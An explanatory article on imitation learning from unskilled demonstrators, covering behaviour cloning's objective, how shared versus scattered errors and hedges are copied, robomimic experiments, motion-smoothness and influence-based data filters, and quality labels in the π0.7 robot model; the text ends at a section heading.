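# Learning from demonstrators who lack competence: robots, chess players and language models

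## What a model copies when it learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on recordings of a person or another model performing a task. The performer is called the demonstrator, and can be a human steering a robot arm by remote control, a contractor writing answers to questions, or a larger language model. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

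Behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action, with no measure of whether that action was good. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times and a program turned the roughly 90,000 logged events into autopilots. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call behaviour cloning a foundational technique for large-scale robot control.

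Chat models go through the same process under another name. After a language model has learned to continue text from a huge general collection, developers usually train it further on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard SFT procedure under the heading of behaviour cloning.

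*Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes (Tedrake, 2024), points out that behaviour cloning needs no stated goal or reward; most work assumes that the demonstrator is optimal or close to it. Many demonstrators are less skilled than that, such as novices who operate robots and people who write example answers for chatbots on subjects they may not know.

### The training objective

Suppose the recordings contain $N$ moments, and at moment $i$ the demonstrator faced situation $s_i$ and took action $a_i$. Behaviour cloning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

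$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to the demonstrator's actions. An action with probability 0.9 adds about −0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about −4.6. The sum therefore falls sharply when the policy gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did, whether that was a good move or a blunder.

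The best attainable policy under this objective is a perfect clone of the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues show that maximising the expected log-probability has the same solution as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's answers and the model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two match. If the demonstrator does something in 30% of cases, so does the clone.

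No term in the sum depends on whether the cup reached the rack or the answer was true. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes this precise by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions. A common form of reinforcement learning multiplies each log-probability by an "advantage", which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. SFT is the special case in which the examples come from a fixed dataset and the advantage is always 1, so a wrong drug dose gets the same weight as a correct one.

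The textbook derivations avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator is an expert. Zeng and colleagues write the demonstrator's policy as $\pi^E$, with E for expert, but the formula works unchanged if the demonstrator isn't one. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the same gap in robotics, where the standard loss is derived from an ideal dataset of intended actions, and training on real, imperfect human data instead teaches the robot to imitate the errors.

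The perfect clone is an idealisation. Real networks see limited data and have to generalise, and fitting the demonstrations more closely does not reliably make them more successful. In simulated manipulation tasks, Park and Levine found that success rates held steady or kept rising while the loss on unseen demonstrations got steadily worse. The idealisation is still the right place to start because it shows what training optimises for.

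### A hundred writers and one question

Suppose 100 people answer the same question, and 40 get it right. The effect of the 60 wrong answers on a model trained to imitate all 100 depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

Take scattered errors first, mistakes that differ from one demonstrator or attempt to the next. Let the 60 wrong answers spread evenly over 12 alternatives, five writers to each. The sum of log-probabilities is largest when the policy matches the counts, so a perfect clone puts 0.40 on the right answer and 0.05 on each wrong one. If it samples, drawing answers at random in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, exactly like a writer picked at random. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time, since 0.40 beats 0.05. (Low-temperature sampling, which tilts the draw towards likelier answers, falls in between.)

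If all 60 mistaken writers make the same error, called a shared error, the clone puts a probability of 0.60 on that wrong answer. Sampling still gives the right answer 40% of the time, but the most likely answer is now always wrong, even though the average writer is as accurate as before.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, makes a common claim about imitation, that a model can at best become as good as the demonstrator it imitates. Tedrake replies that this limit is not strictly true. In the example, the claim holds for a clone that samples its answers but fails for one that always gives its most likely answer. The second clone's score goes from 40% to either 100% or zero, depending on how the writers' errors are distributed, which can't be determined from their average score.

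A theoretical result draws the same dividing line. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who always knows the right action, but whose visible action is replaced by noise a fraction $\eta$ of the time. The noise puts at most probability $\rho$ on any single action. They prove that a learner can recover the right actions, without knowing what the noise looks like, when $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$. Their proof is for a learner that can also query the expert in situations it reaches itself, which plain behaviour cloning does not allow. The condition is equivalent to $1-\eta > \eta\rho$, which means the right action must be more probable than noise can make any wrong one. The scattered errors above meet the condition, since $0.6 \times (1 + 1/12) = 0.65$, but the shared error does not, since $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.

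Experiments support this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet the best network classified over 90% of clean test images correctly. They then biased the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

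*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the closest test for text. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version, and in the other they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. At 86 million parameters, the models' most likely answers were right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. In a further run, 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, the same proportions as among the 100 writers. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. A perfect clone would have preferred it in all of them, so the arithmetic predicts the direction of the effect but overstates its size.

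Krestnikov also checked whether the models did anything beyond copying frequencies. Exact copying would have given the right solution 50% of the probability. The models gave it 59% when the errors were random and about 49% when they followed the false rule. So models of that size do seem to give the right solution modestly more probability than copying would, but not when the errors follow a consistent rule.

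A single demonstrator can produce scattered errors too. Bain and Sammut built a separate decision-tree autopilot from each pilot's flights. The logs were full of spurious actions caused by inconsistency and inattention. The learning program pruned branches that rested on few examples, and the resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Researchers call this the clean-up effect. A bad habit that a pilot repeated on all 30 flights would presumably have survived the pruning, because the program could not have distinguished it from good technique.

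### Two senses of confidence

A clone can copy the writers' hedges as well as their wrong answers. Suppose that 10 of the 100 writers open with "I'm not sure, but", and that 4 of those 10 are right, the same proportion as in the whole group. A perfect clone that samples its answers will hedge 10% of the time, as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A clone that always gives its most likely answer will never hedge, even when that answer is always wrong, because 90 of the writers did not hedge. If the writers who hedged had been wrong more often than the others, the clone that samples would copy that pattern too, and its hedges would carry some information about the writers' doubts, but not about the model's own knowledge.

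"Confidence" here means either the probability that a policy puts on an action or stated confidence. Stated confidence is how sure an answer sounds, including whether it contains hedges or "I don't know". Either kind is well calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell in advance which answers will be wrong.

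A faithful copy can be badly calibrated about the truth. The clone gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.40 when the writers' errors are scattered and that answer is always right, but 0.60 when the writers share an error and it is always wrong. The clone is more confident when it is wrong because its probabilities accurately forecast what a writer would say.

For a robot arm, the first kind of confidence is the probability its policy assigns to a movement. Many recent robot policies divide each dimension of motion into discrete steps and choose the most likely step in each. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the chosen steps into one score. If the robot were calibrated, attempts with a score of 80% would succeed 80% of the time. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that training ties these probabilities to the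 next action, not to whether the attempt succeeds. But they expect some connection between the probabilities and success, since a robot should be both more confident and more successful in familiar situations.

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) found no connection between confidence and success in one widely used policy, OpenVLA. Godwin notes that a robot can miss its grasp and go on issuing confident actions, because imitation never taught it whether the behaviour works. The policy completed 58 of 100 simulated test set-ups, and Godwin measured how often a failed attempt had lower confidence than a successful one. The policy scored 0.45, where chance would give 0.5. After further training on which attempts had succeeded and which had failed, the score rose to 0.73, though completed tasks fell to 55 on average. The result covers only one policy in one simulator, but the improvement came from information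 about outcomes, which the cloning objective leaves out.

A robot arm can also have something like stated confidence. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) lists speech, visual displays and motion as ways for a robot to convey doubt, and reports that hesitation is the most studied motion. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), people read a robot's uncertainty more reliably when designers have built it into the robot's motion. A clone gets its way of moving from its operators, so if they reached for objects briskly, the arm will probably do the same, even when it is reaching for the wrong place.

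A chat model has both kinds of confidence, one in its internal token probabilities and the other in the wording of its answers. The two can differ, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that users see only the wording. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared them on multiple-choice questions using calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two were similarly calibrated in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with stated confidence often slightly better.

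*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This seems correct as an account of the cloning objective, but it is too strong as a description of finished chat models, given the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Those models, however, have had other training in addition to imitation.

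### What the demonstrator knows, and compared with what

To call a demonstrator incompetent is to make a comparison, and people make three different ones without always saying which.

The demonstrator may know less than the task needs. A novice who cannot line up a peg with a hole records clumsy or failed attempts, and a writer without medical training may give the wrong dose. Much of what a model learns from such examples depends on whether the demonstrators make different mistakes or the same ones.

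A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, so it may already favour the right answer to a question that the hired writer gets wrong. Cloning the writer raises the probability of the wrong answer. Because probabilities sum to one, this lowers the probability of other answers, possibly including the right one.

The demonstrator may also know more than the model. Suppose a physician writes a correct, unhedged answer that draws on facts the model never learned. The example is true, but the model may learn from it mainly to write sentences that sound just as confident. Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that whether the demonstrator knows more or less than the model, the clone ends up with confidence that doesn't match its own knowledge.

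These situations overlap, since a writer can know too little to answer a question well and still know more about it than the model does. They also call for different responses. Hiring better demonstrators fixes the shortfall on the task, but may widen the gap between what the demonstrators know and what the model knows.

Four remedies recur in robotics and language modelling, and each adds a judgement of quality that the training sum lacks. Filtering removes demonstrations that a person or program has judged poor. Weighting keeps all the demonstrations but counts those from more skilled demonstrators more heavily. Quality labelling also keeps them all, but marks the poor ones as poor during training so that a user can later ask the model for good behaviour. Expert gating comes earlier than the other three and lets only qualified people write or approve demonstrations.

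## Six robot operators of unequal skill

Robomimic, a set of recordings with the operators sorted by skill, is a common test bed for learning from unskilled demonstrators. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and these pairs are labelled "better", "okay" and "worse" in the study. On most tasks, each person recorded 50 demonstrations.

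Two of the tasks matter most here. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which takes much more precision.

Every demonstration from the six operators on these two tasks succeeds, so the operators differ in how well they performed the tasks. On Square, the better pair needed 185 time steps on average, about nine seconds. The worse pair needed 357, and their times varied about three times as much. Mandlekar and colleagues also list unsteady movement and missed grasps as signs of poor skill.

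The researchers trained several kinds of policy on these recordings. Plain behaviour cloning uses only the current positions of the arm and the objects. Another version adds a recurrent neural network, which gives the policy a memory of recent steps. At regular points in training, each policy made 50 attempts at the task. The study reports the best success rate that each training run reached, averaged over three runs. This overstates every policy's performance a little, but choosing policies by the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations gave success rates 10% to 100% below the best available.

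| Square demonstrations from | Number | Average steps | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay pair | 100 | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse pair | 100 | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay pairs | 200 | 225 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and worse pairs | 200 | 311 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
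| All six operators | 300 | 269 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator, recorded separately | 200 | 151 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The worse pair of operators got the nut onto the rod in every recording, but the plain clone of their behaviour succeeded in only 22% of attempts. A perfect clone would have been slow and clumsy but succeeded every time. Real clones make small errors, and each error can leave the arm in a position that appears in none of the recordings, where the clone's next prediction is less reliable.

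*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) restates a classical bound on how bad this can get. The clone falls short of its demonstrator by at most $H^2\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon$ is the average error per step. The worse pair's demonstrations were almost twice as long as the better pair's, so the bound is nearly four times as high for the same error per step. The bound describes the worst case and can't predict the 22%, but it gives one reason why slow, meandering demonstrations are harder to learn from even when they succeed.

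On Can, the easier task, the operators' skill made less difference to cloning with memory, which reached 92.0% with the worse pair's demonstrations and 99.3% with the better pair's. The gap was still wide for plain cloning, at 56.7% against 83.3%.

### Adding poor demonstrations to good ones

When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse pair's 100 Square demonstrations to the better pair's, the success rate of plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while that of cloning with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%.

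The study's explanation builds on the fact that people don't act only on what is in front of them. Suppose the gripper is open just above the nut. The operator may be coming down for a first attempt or backing off after a miss, and the current positions alone don't show which. A policy without memory has to make one prediction for both cases, but a policy with memory can use the last few steps to tell them apart. It may also detect whether the arm has been moving quickly or hesitantly and continue in that style, though the study didn't test this.

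The mixture also has twice as many demonstrations as the better pair's set, so the rise of 7.3 points combines the effect of more data with the effect of worse data. Separating the two effects would require 200 demonstrations from the better pair, which robomimic doesn't have. The closest available comparison is the set of 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, on which cloning with memory reached 84.0%. That suggests another 100 good demonstrations would have helped more than the 100 poor ones did, although one person's recordings are also more uniform than four people's.

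The learner with memory scored 74.0% when trained on demonstrations from the better and okay pairs, and 73.3% when trained on those from the better and worse pairs, so the skill of the extra operators hardly mattered. It mattered a good deal for plain cloning, which scored 56.7% with the okay pair's demonstrations added and 46.7% with the worse pair's. Whether poor demonstrations are worth keeping therefore depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator.

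### Recorded failures and learning from rewards

All the operators above eventually succeeded. To study the effect of outright failures, Mandlekar and colleagues built another dataset, Can-Paired. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the correct bin and the other throwing it out of the work area. The movements in each pair are similar until the operator grasps the can.

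A perfect clone that samples its actions would succeed half the time on this set. Plain cloning reached 64.0% and cloning with memory 70.0%. These are again the best results during training, which may account for part of the excess over 50%. Cloning with memory is nearly perfect on Can when it trains on 100 good demonstrations and no throws, so the throws lowered its success rate by about 30 points.

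Offline reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, uses information about which demonstrations failed. It learns from the same fixed recordings, but each step also carries a reward, which in this study was 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. The algorithm uses these rewards to estimate how much future reward each action leads to, and it prefers actions with high estimates. The main danger is that it overestimates the reward from actions nobody tried. To reduce this risk, Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support.

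BCQ and CQL both did worse than plain cloning on Can-Paired, scoring 44.7% and 6.0% respectively. On Square with all six operators, they scored 14.0% and 0.7%, against 52.7% for plain cloning.

The algorithms can work on other data. Mandlekar and colleagues also collected attempts at lifting a cube from a reinforcement learning program at successive stages of its training. Most of these attempts were poor, but BCQ reached 91.3% when trained on them, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. Unlike people, the program chose each action from the current state alone and tried a wide range of good and bad actions over its training. The six operators' demonstrations also all earn the same final reward, so the rewards carry little information about who was skilled.

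The best result on Can-Paired was 75.3%, from IRIS, a method that combines reward estimates with a memory of past steps. That is far from perfect, even though half the demonstrations in the set are clean successes. Information about outcomes was not enough, because the algorithm also had to identify which of the many steps before an outcome had caused it. These algorithms date from 2021, and later ones may do better.

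### Filtering by the look of the motion

A simpler response is filtering, which, unlike quality labelling or ILEED, produces a data set that any learner can use. ILEED estimates each operator's skill during training and has its own results on robomimic.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) tested filtering demonstrations by the operators' skill labels, which would be the upper limit for a filter that has to infer skill. The learner was a diffusion policy, a more recent kind that starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. On the Square task, the policy succeeded in 87% of attempts when trained on all the demonstrations and 85% when trained on the best half according to the labels, so filtering by known skill did not improve this learner's performance on this task.

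The labels helped far more on recordings by 15 lay users, which contain much more trial and error. They raised success from 44% to 73% on Square and from 31% to 71% on Can. So filtering can help a lot when most of the data are poor.

In practice nobody has labels for every demonstration, so Sojib and colleagues propose ranking them by spectral power. Their program records the position of the robot's hand at each step and uses a Fourier transform to split the motion into slow and fast oscillations. It then squares the strength of each oscillation and adds the squares over all frequencies and all three directions. A low total should mean smooth motion, so the user discards the demonstrations with the highest totals.

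This method doesn't need skill labels, robot trials or trusted examples. Ranking a data set took 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods. After the program removed half of the lay users' demonstrations, success rose to 86% on Can and 79% on Square, higher than with the skill labels. When the policies worked from camera images, success rose less, from 5% to 21% on Can and from 21% to 34% on Square.

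Sojib and colleagues also tried the filter with five older adults at a retirement facility, who taught a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune π0.5, a pretrained robot model. Using the filter to discard 40% of the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%. The rate rose for all five participants, though for one it rose only from 10% to 15%, and each individual rate was measured over 20 attempts.

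It is less clear what the score measures. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the positions themselves:

$$\sum_{k} |X(k)|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $x(t)$ is the hand's position at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $X(k)$ is the strength of the motion at frequency $k$. The right-hand side contains no measure of jerkiness. If an operator makes the same movement at half the speed, the total roughly quadruples, however smooth the movement is. Unless the code corrects for length, the published formula therefore ranks demonstrations largely by how long they took. That would still work well on robomimic, where the less skilled operators were slower.

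Kulkarni and colleagues' RINSE measures smoothness in two other ways. Spectral Arc Length (SAL) splits the hand's speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve, which is longer when jagged. Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED) fits a smooth curve to the path between one opening or closing of the gripper and the next, and measures how far the real path strays from that curve.

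Their argument for smoothness rests on a decomposition of the training loss. If the loss is the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions, then on average

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \mu^*(s) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}[a \mid s],$$

where $\mu^*(s)$ is the average recorded action in situation $s$. Training can shrink the first term. The second is the spread of the recorded actions around their average, and no policy can reduce it, but removing erratic demonstrations can. The price is a smaller data set. The argument covers only scattered errors, since a shared error adds nothing to the spread and becomes part of the average that the policy learns.

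RINSE's results vary by task. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, training on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations, as ranked by SAL, gave 55% success, against 39% for the full set. On Square, neither SAL's nor TED's selection beat the full set's 76%, although TED's reached 75% with a sixth of the data. With a real arm pushing a block, the best half by TED gave 88%, compared with 68% for the full set and an average of 59% for random halves. The random halves did worse than the full set, so the gain did not come from using less data.

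Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, then tested what these scores measure by comparing demonstrations from robomimic's better and worse pairs of operators on Can, two at a time. SAL rated the better operator's demonstration smoother in 95% of comparisons, but choosing the shorter demonstration identified the better operator in 96%. Among 40 demonstrations of similar length, SAL's figure fell to 63%, where chance is 50%. Average jerk, the crude measure that SAL was meant to replace, reached 90%. Only seven of those 40 came from the worse pair, so these figures are imprecise, but SAL's figure also fell on Square, from 90% to 48%.

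A smooth motion can also fail. Bassi tested this on 3,900 machine-generated attempts at Can, all 150 steps long, of which 18% succeeded. When a success was compared with a failure, the success scored as smoother 45% of the time under SAL and 38% under TED, both worse than chance. Many of the failed attempts hovered gently without following through with the grasp, and a smooth curve fits hovering very well. Successful attempts needed large, decisive movements around the moment of contact. Policies trained on the subset selected using TED succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 36% for random subsets of the same size.

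The filter selected demonstrations that were smooth but failed, much as a person can seem assured without being competent. This doesn't refute RINSE, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failures, and they acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can still be poor. Bassi also had to rebuild TED from its published description, and the failures came from a program rather than human operators. It is fair to conclude that a smoothness filter needs a separate check on whether the task succeeded.

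Bassi's results also depended on the learner. Filtering by jerk made no clear difference to an ordinary cloned policy but significantly improved a diffusion policy.

Tests with planted errors support the same conclusion. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) compared seven quality scores and found that small disturbances in the motion were easy to detect and worth removing. No score based only on the actions detected structural errors, and filtering by those scores did not improve the policy. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi recommends judging a filter by the policy it produces rather than the errors it catches, and cutting all demonstrations to the same length before scoring them. One score based on nearest neighbours did well on average, but its results varied so much between runs that a single run could produce a policy no better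 than one trained without filtering.

### Filtering by the effect on the policy

If demonstrations should be judged by the policy they produce, a filter could estimate each one's effect on that policy directly. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would measure this effect, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Influence functions approximate the result mathematically from a single trained policy.

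Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ as the rate at which the policy's expected result $J$ changes when $\xi$ gets a little more weight $\epsilon$ in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \left.\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the training loss on the demonstration, and $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The influence is positive if fitting the demonstration more closely would make the policy succeed more often.

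$J$ depends on what happens when the robot acts, and no formula gives that, so CUPID needs robot trials, 100 in simulation or 25 on a real arm. For every action in a trial, the program estimates how much a given demonstration made that action more likely. It adds up these estimates, multiplies the sum by +1 if the trial succeeded and −1 if it failed, and averages the results over the trials. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed trials more likely rank lowest.

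In a task called TuckBox, the robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Operators slid the bin there in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it first in the rest. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on data that CUPID had filtered or selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Choosing demonstrations by the quality of their motion did not fix the problem, because the sliding demonstrations were more uniform and so scored better. All the demonstrations were competent when recorded, so no measure of the operators' skill could have revealed the fault.

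On robomimic, CUPID also often selected demonstrations with lower skill labels than those chosen by a rival filter aimed at quality, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Filtering helped even a large robot model with broad pretraining, π0, which performed better after fine-tuning on CUPID's selection than on the unfiltered demonstrations.

Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any Square demonstration made the policy worse. When Sojib and colleagues ran CUPID themselves, it removed half the data and success on Square fell from 87% to 77%. These results might suggest that every Square demonstration is valuable, including those from the worse pair of operators.

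Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a different reading in *TUCO*. CUPID scores demonstrations one at a time, so two near-copies of a useful demonstration both rank highly, although the second adds little. TUCO starts from the same kind of influence estimates but keeps a separate one for each trial. It selects demonstrations step by step, favouring those that support successful trials in ways that the ones already chosen do not. With half of the Square demonstrations removed, TUCO's policies beat CUPID's by 14.2 points and also beat training on the full set. So at least part of the loss on Square came from how CUPID chose demonstrations, not from filtering itself.

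Zhu and colleagues then used TUCO to choose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations as extra training data for a real robot, guided by 10 recorded successes per task. The robot's average success rate over three tasks was 85.8%, compared with 73.3% using demonstrations selected with CUPID and 25.8% using either a random half or the whole set.

Trusted examples can replace robot trials altogether. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, QoQ, that starts with a few demonstrations that a person knows to be good. For each step in the training data, the program computes the direction in which learning that step would push the policy's parameters. It compares this direction with those for every step in the trusted demonstrations and scores the step by its similarity to the closest match. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Using only the closest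 match avoids penalizing a step in which the arm reaches for an object for being unlike a step in which it lets go.

Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on Can-Paired, where offline reinforcement learning had failed. When QoQ was given 10 trusted successes, 99.4% of the steps it kept came from successful demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the best rival filter. They also tested it on a real robot arm grasping a banana, with 60 successes and 40 failures in the training data. Of the steps QoQ kept, 83.6% were good, and the policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best rival.

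In both experiments, Lee and colleagues helped the program by giving it the number of successful demonstrations to keep, which a user with unsorted data would not know. For Can-Paired, they also cut the reaching movement out of the trusted examples because successes and failures share it. That requires knowing in advance where the failures happen. If the trusted examples leave out a valid approach to the task, QoQ will presumably rank demonstrations of that approach too low.

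QoQ can also work without trusted examples, but it then needs robot trials again. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues trained a policy on 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations, and it succeeded in five of 20 attempts. They scored each demonstration by its resemblance to the five successes minus its resemblance to the 15 failures, and kept the top 100. A policy trained on those opened the cabinet more often than the one trained on all 150.

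## Folding T-shirts from demonstrations graded for quality

Filtering out a poor recording of someone folding a shirt usually discards a good deal of competent folding too. Quality labelling keeps the whole recording and trains the model with a label that marks it as poor. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach for π0.7, which it released in April 2026.

π0.7 is a model of about five billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe training it on data that robotics teams often filter out, including slow, clumsy and failed demonstrations. They also added attempts that the company's earlier models had made on their own during testing. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of the model, the company acknowledges that such attempts would ordinarily risk teaching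 lower-quality actions.

### What the labels record

Every training episode comes with three labels, which the model receives as text alongside the task instruction:

- Speed is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. Most of the robots run at 50 steps a second, so each bin is ten seconds wide.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5, given by a person.
- Mistake is true or false, and applies to a segment of the episode. Annotators mark the stretches where the robot missed a grasp, for example, or began the wrong subtask.

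In one example, the text gives the task (peel vegetables), the current subtask (pick up the peeler), a speed of 8000, a quality of 5 and a mistake label of false. These labels describe a clean episode of about 160 seconds.

During training, the program leaves out all three labels in 15% of examples, and occasionally leaves out just one, so the model also learns to act without them. At run time, the user always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. For speed, the user requests the 15th percentile of episode length for the task, so only 15% of recorded episodes were faster.

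The user can also amplify the effect of the labels with classifier-free guidance. The program compares the model's predictions with and without the labels, then pushes the movement further in the direction the labels shift it. The guidance needs to be mild, because strong settings can make a robot's motions too aggressive.

### Predicting actions given the grade

With labels, the training objective from behaviour cloning gains one more input. If $m_i$ stands for the labels on example $i$, training maximises

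$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, m_i).$$

A perfect clone now matches the demonstrators' habits separately for each grade. Suppose 100 recordings show a crumpled shirt that is better picked up by the shoulders than by the hem. Graders gave 40 recordings a 5 and 60 a 2. The operators chose the shoulders in 36 of the good recordings and 12 of the poor ones. Without labels, a perfect clone chooses the shoulders 48% of the time, so its most likely action is the worse one. With labels, it chooses the shoulders 90% of the time when asked for quality 5 and 20% of the time when asked for quality 2.

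The poor recordings in this example mostly share one error, and labels can deal with it provided the graders recognise it.

Ai and colleagues describe the danger of unlabelled data as averaging. A policy trained on squared error literally averages the actions it learns from, so it will reach for the middle of the shirt if half the operators went left and half went right. π0.7 generates movements by refining random noise, much as a diffusion policy does, so it can reach for one side or the other. For such a model, "averaging" mostly means performing good and bad actions in the proportions found in the data.

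The labels also change the part of the loss that no policy can reduce, the spread of the recorded actions in a given situation. For a single dimension of movement, a standard identity splits this spread in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[a \mid s] = \mathbb{E}_m\,\mathrm{Var}[a \mid s, m] + \mathrm{Var}_m\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid s, m].$$

The last term is the difference between what operators typically do in good episodes and in poor ones. A policy given the labels can predict that difference, so only the spread within each grade remains. Unlike a smoothness filter, labels reduce the spread without deleting any data.

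This explains why labelled poor data need not do harm, but not why they should help. A perfect clone asked for quality 5 would draw only on episodes graded 5, as if a filter had removed the rest. Any benefit must come from how a real network generalises. It uses the same parameters for every grade, so a badly folded shirt can still teach it what cloth looks like and how cloth moves when pulled. Ai and colleagues also say that poor data cover more situations, which makes the policy more robust. A clumsy demonstration may show a shirt sliding off the table, which clean ones rarely do, and then show the recovery, with only the slip marked as a mistake.

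### Eight models trained on laundry

Ai and colleagues tested this on a task in which the robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flattens it, folds it and puts it on a stack. They graded the human operators' demonstrations by speed and the quality of the fold, then made four training sets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, and all of it. On each set they trained two models from scratch, one with the labels and one without.

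The models trained with quality labels kept improving as the training set grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse.

The full set has more than three times as much data as the best 30%, but its average quality is lower. Because size and quality change together, the experiment can't show how much a poor demonstration is worth compared with another good one. It does show that, on this task, a team that already has the poorer 70% should use it with labels, but possibly not without them.

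The result for the unlabelled models differs from what Mandlekar and colleagues found on robomimic, where cloning with memory improved when they added the least skilled operators' demonstrations. π0.7 also has a memory of up to six past images, taken a second apart. Perhaps a model can infer from a few seconds of memory whether an arm is approaching or retreating, but not whether its operator folds neatly. The robomimic sets were also far smaller, so extra demonstrations had more to add.

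A second comparison used the full training data and covered four tasks: the same laundry task, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box. Removing the labels lowered performance on all four, as did removing the episodes recorded while testing earlier models. The gap was widest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. That is unsurprising, since the labelled model is prompted to work fast, while the unlabelled one can only copy the typical pace of its data. Ai and colleagues did not report a model without either the labels or the test episodes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the unlabelled test episodes did harm or the labels would have helped even without those episodes.

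### From returns to advantages

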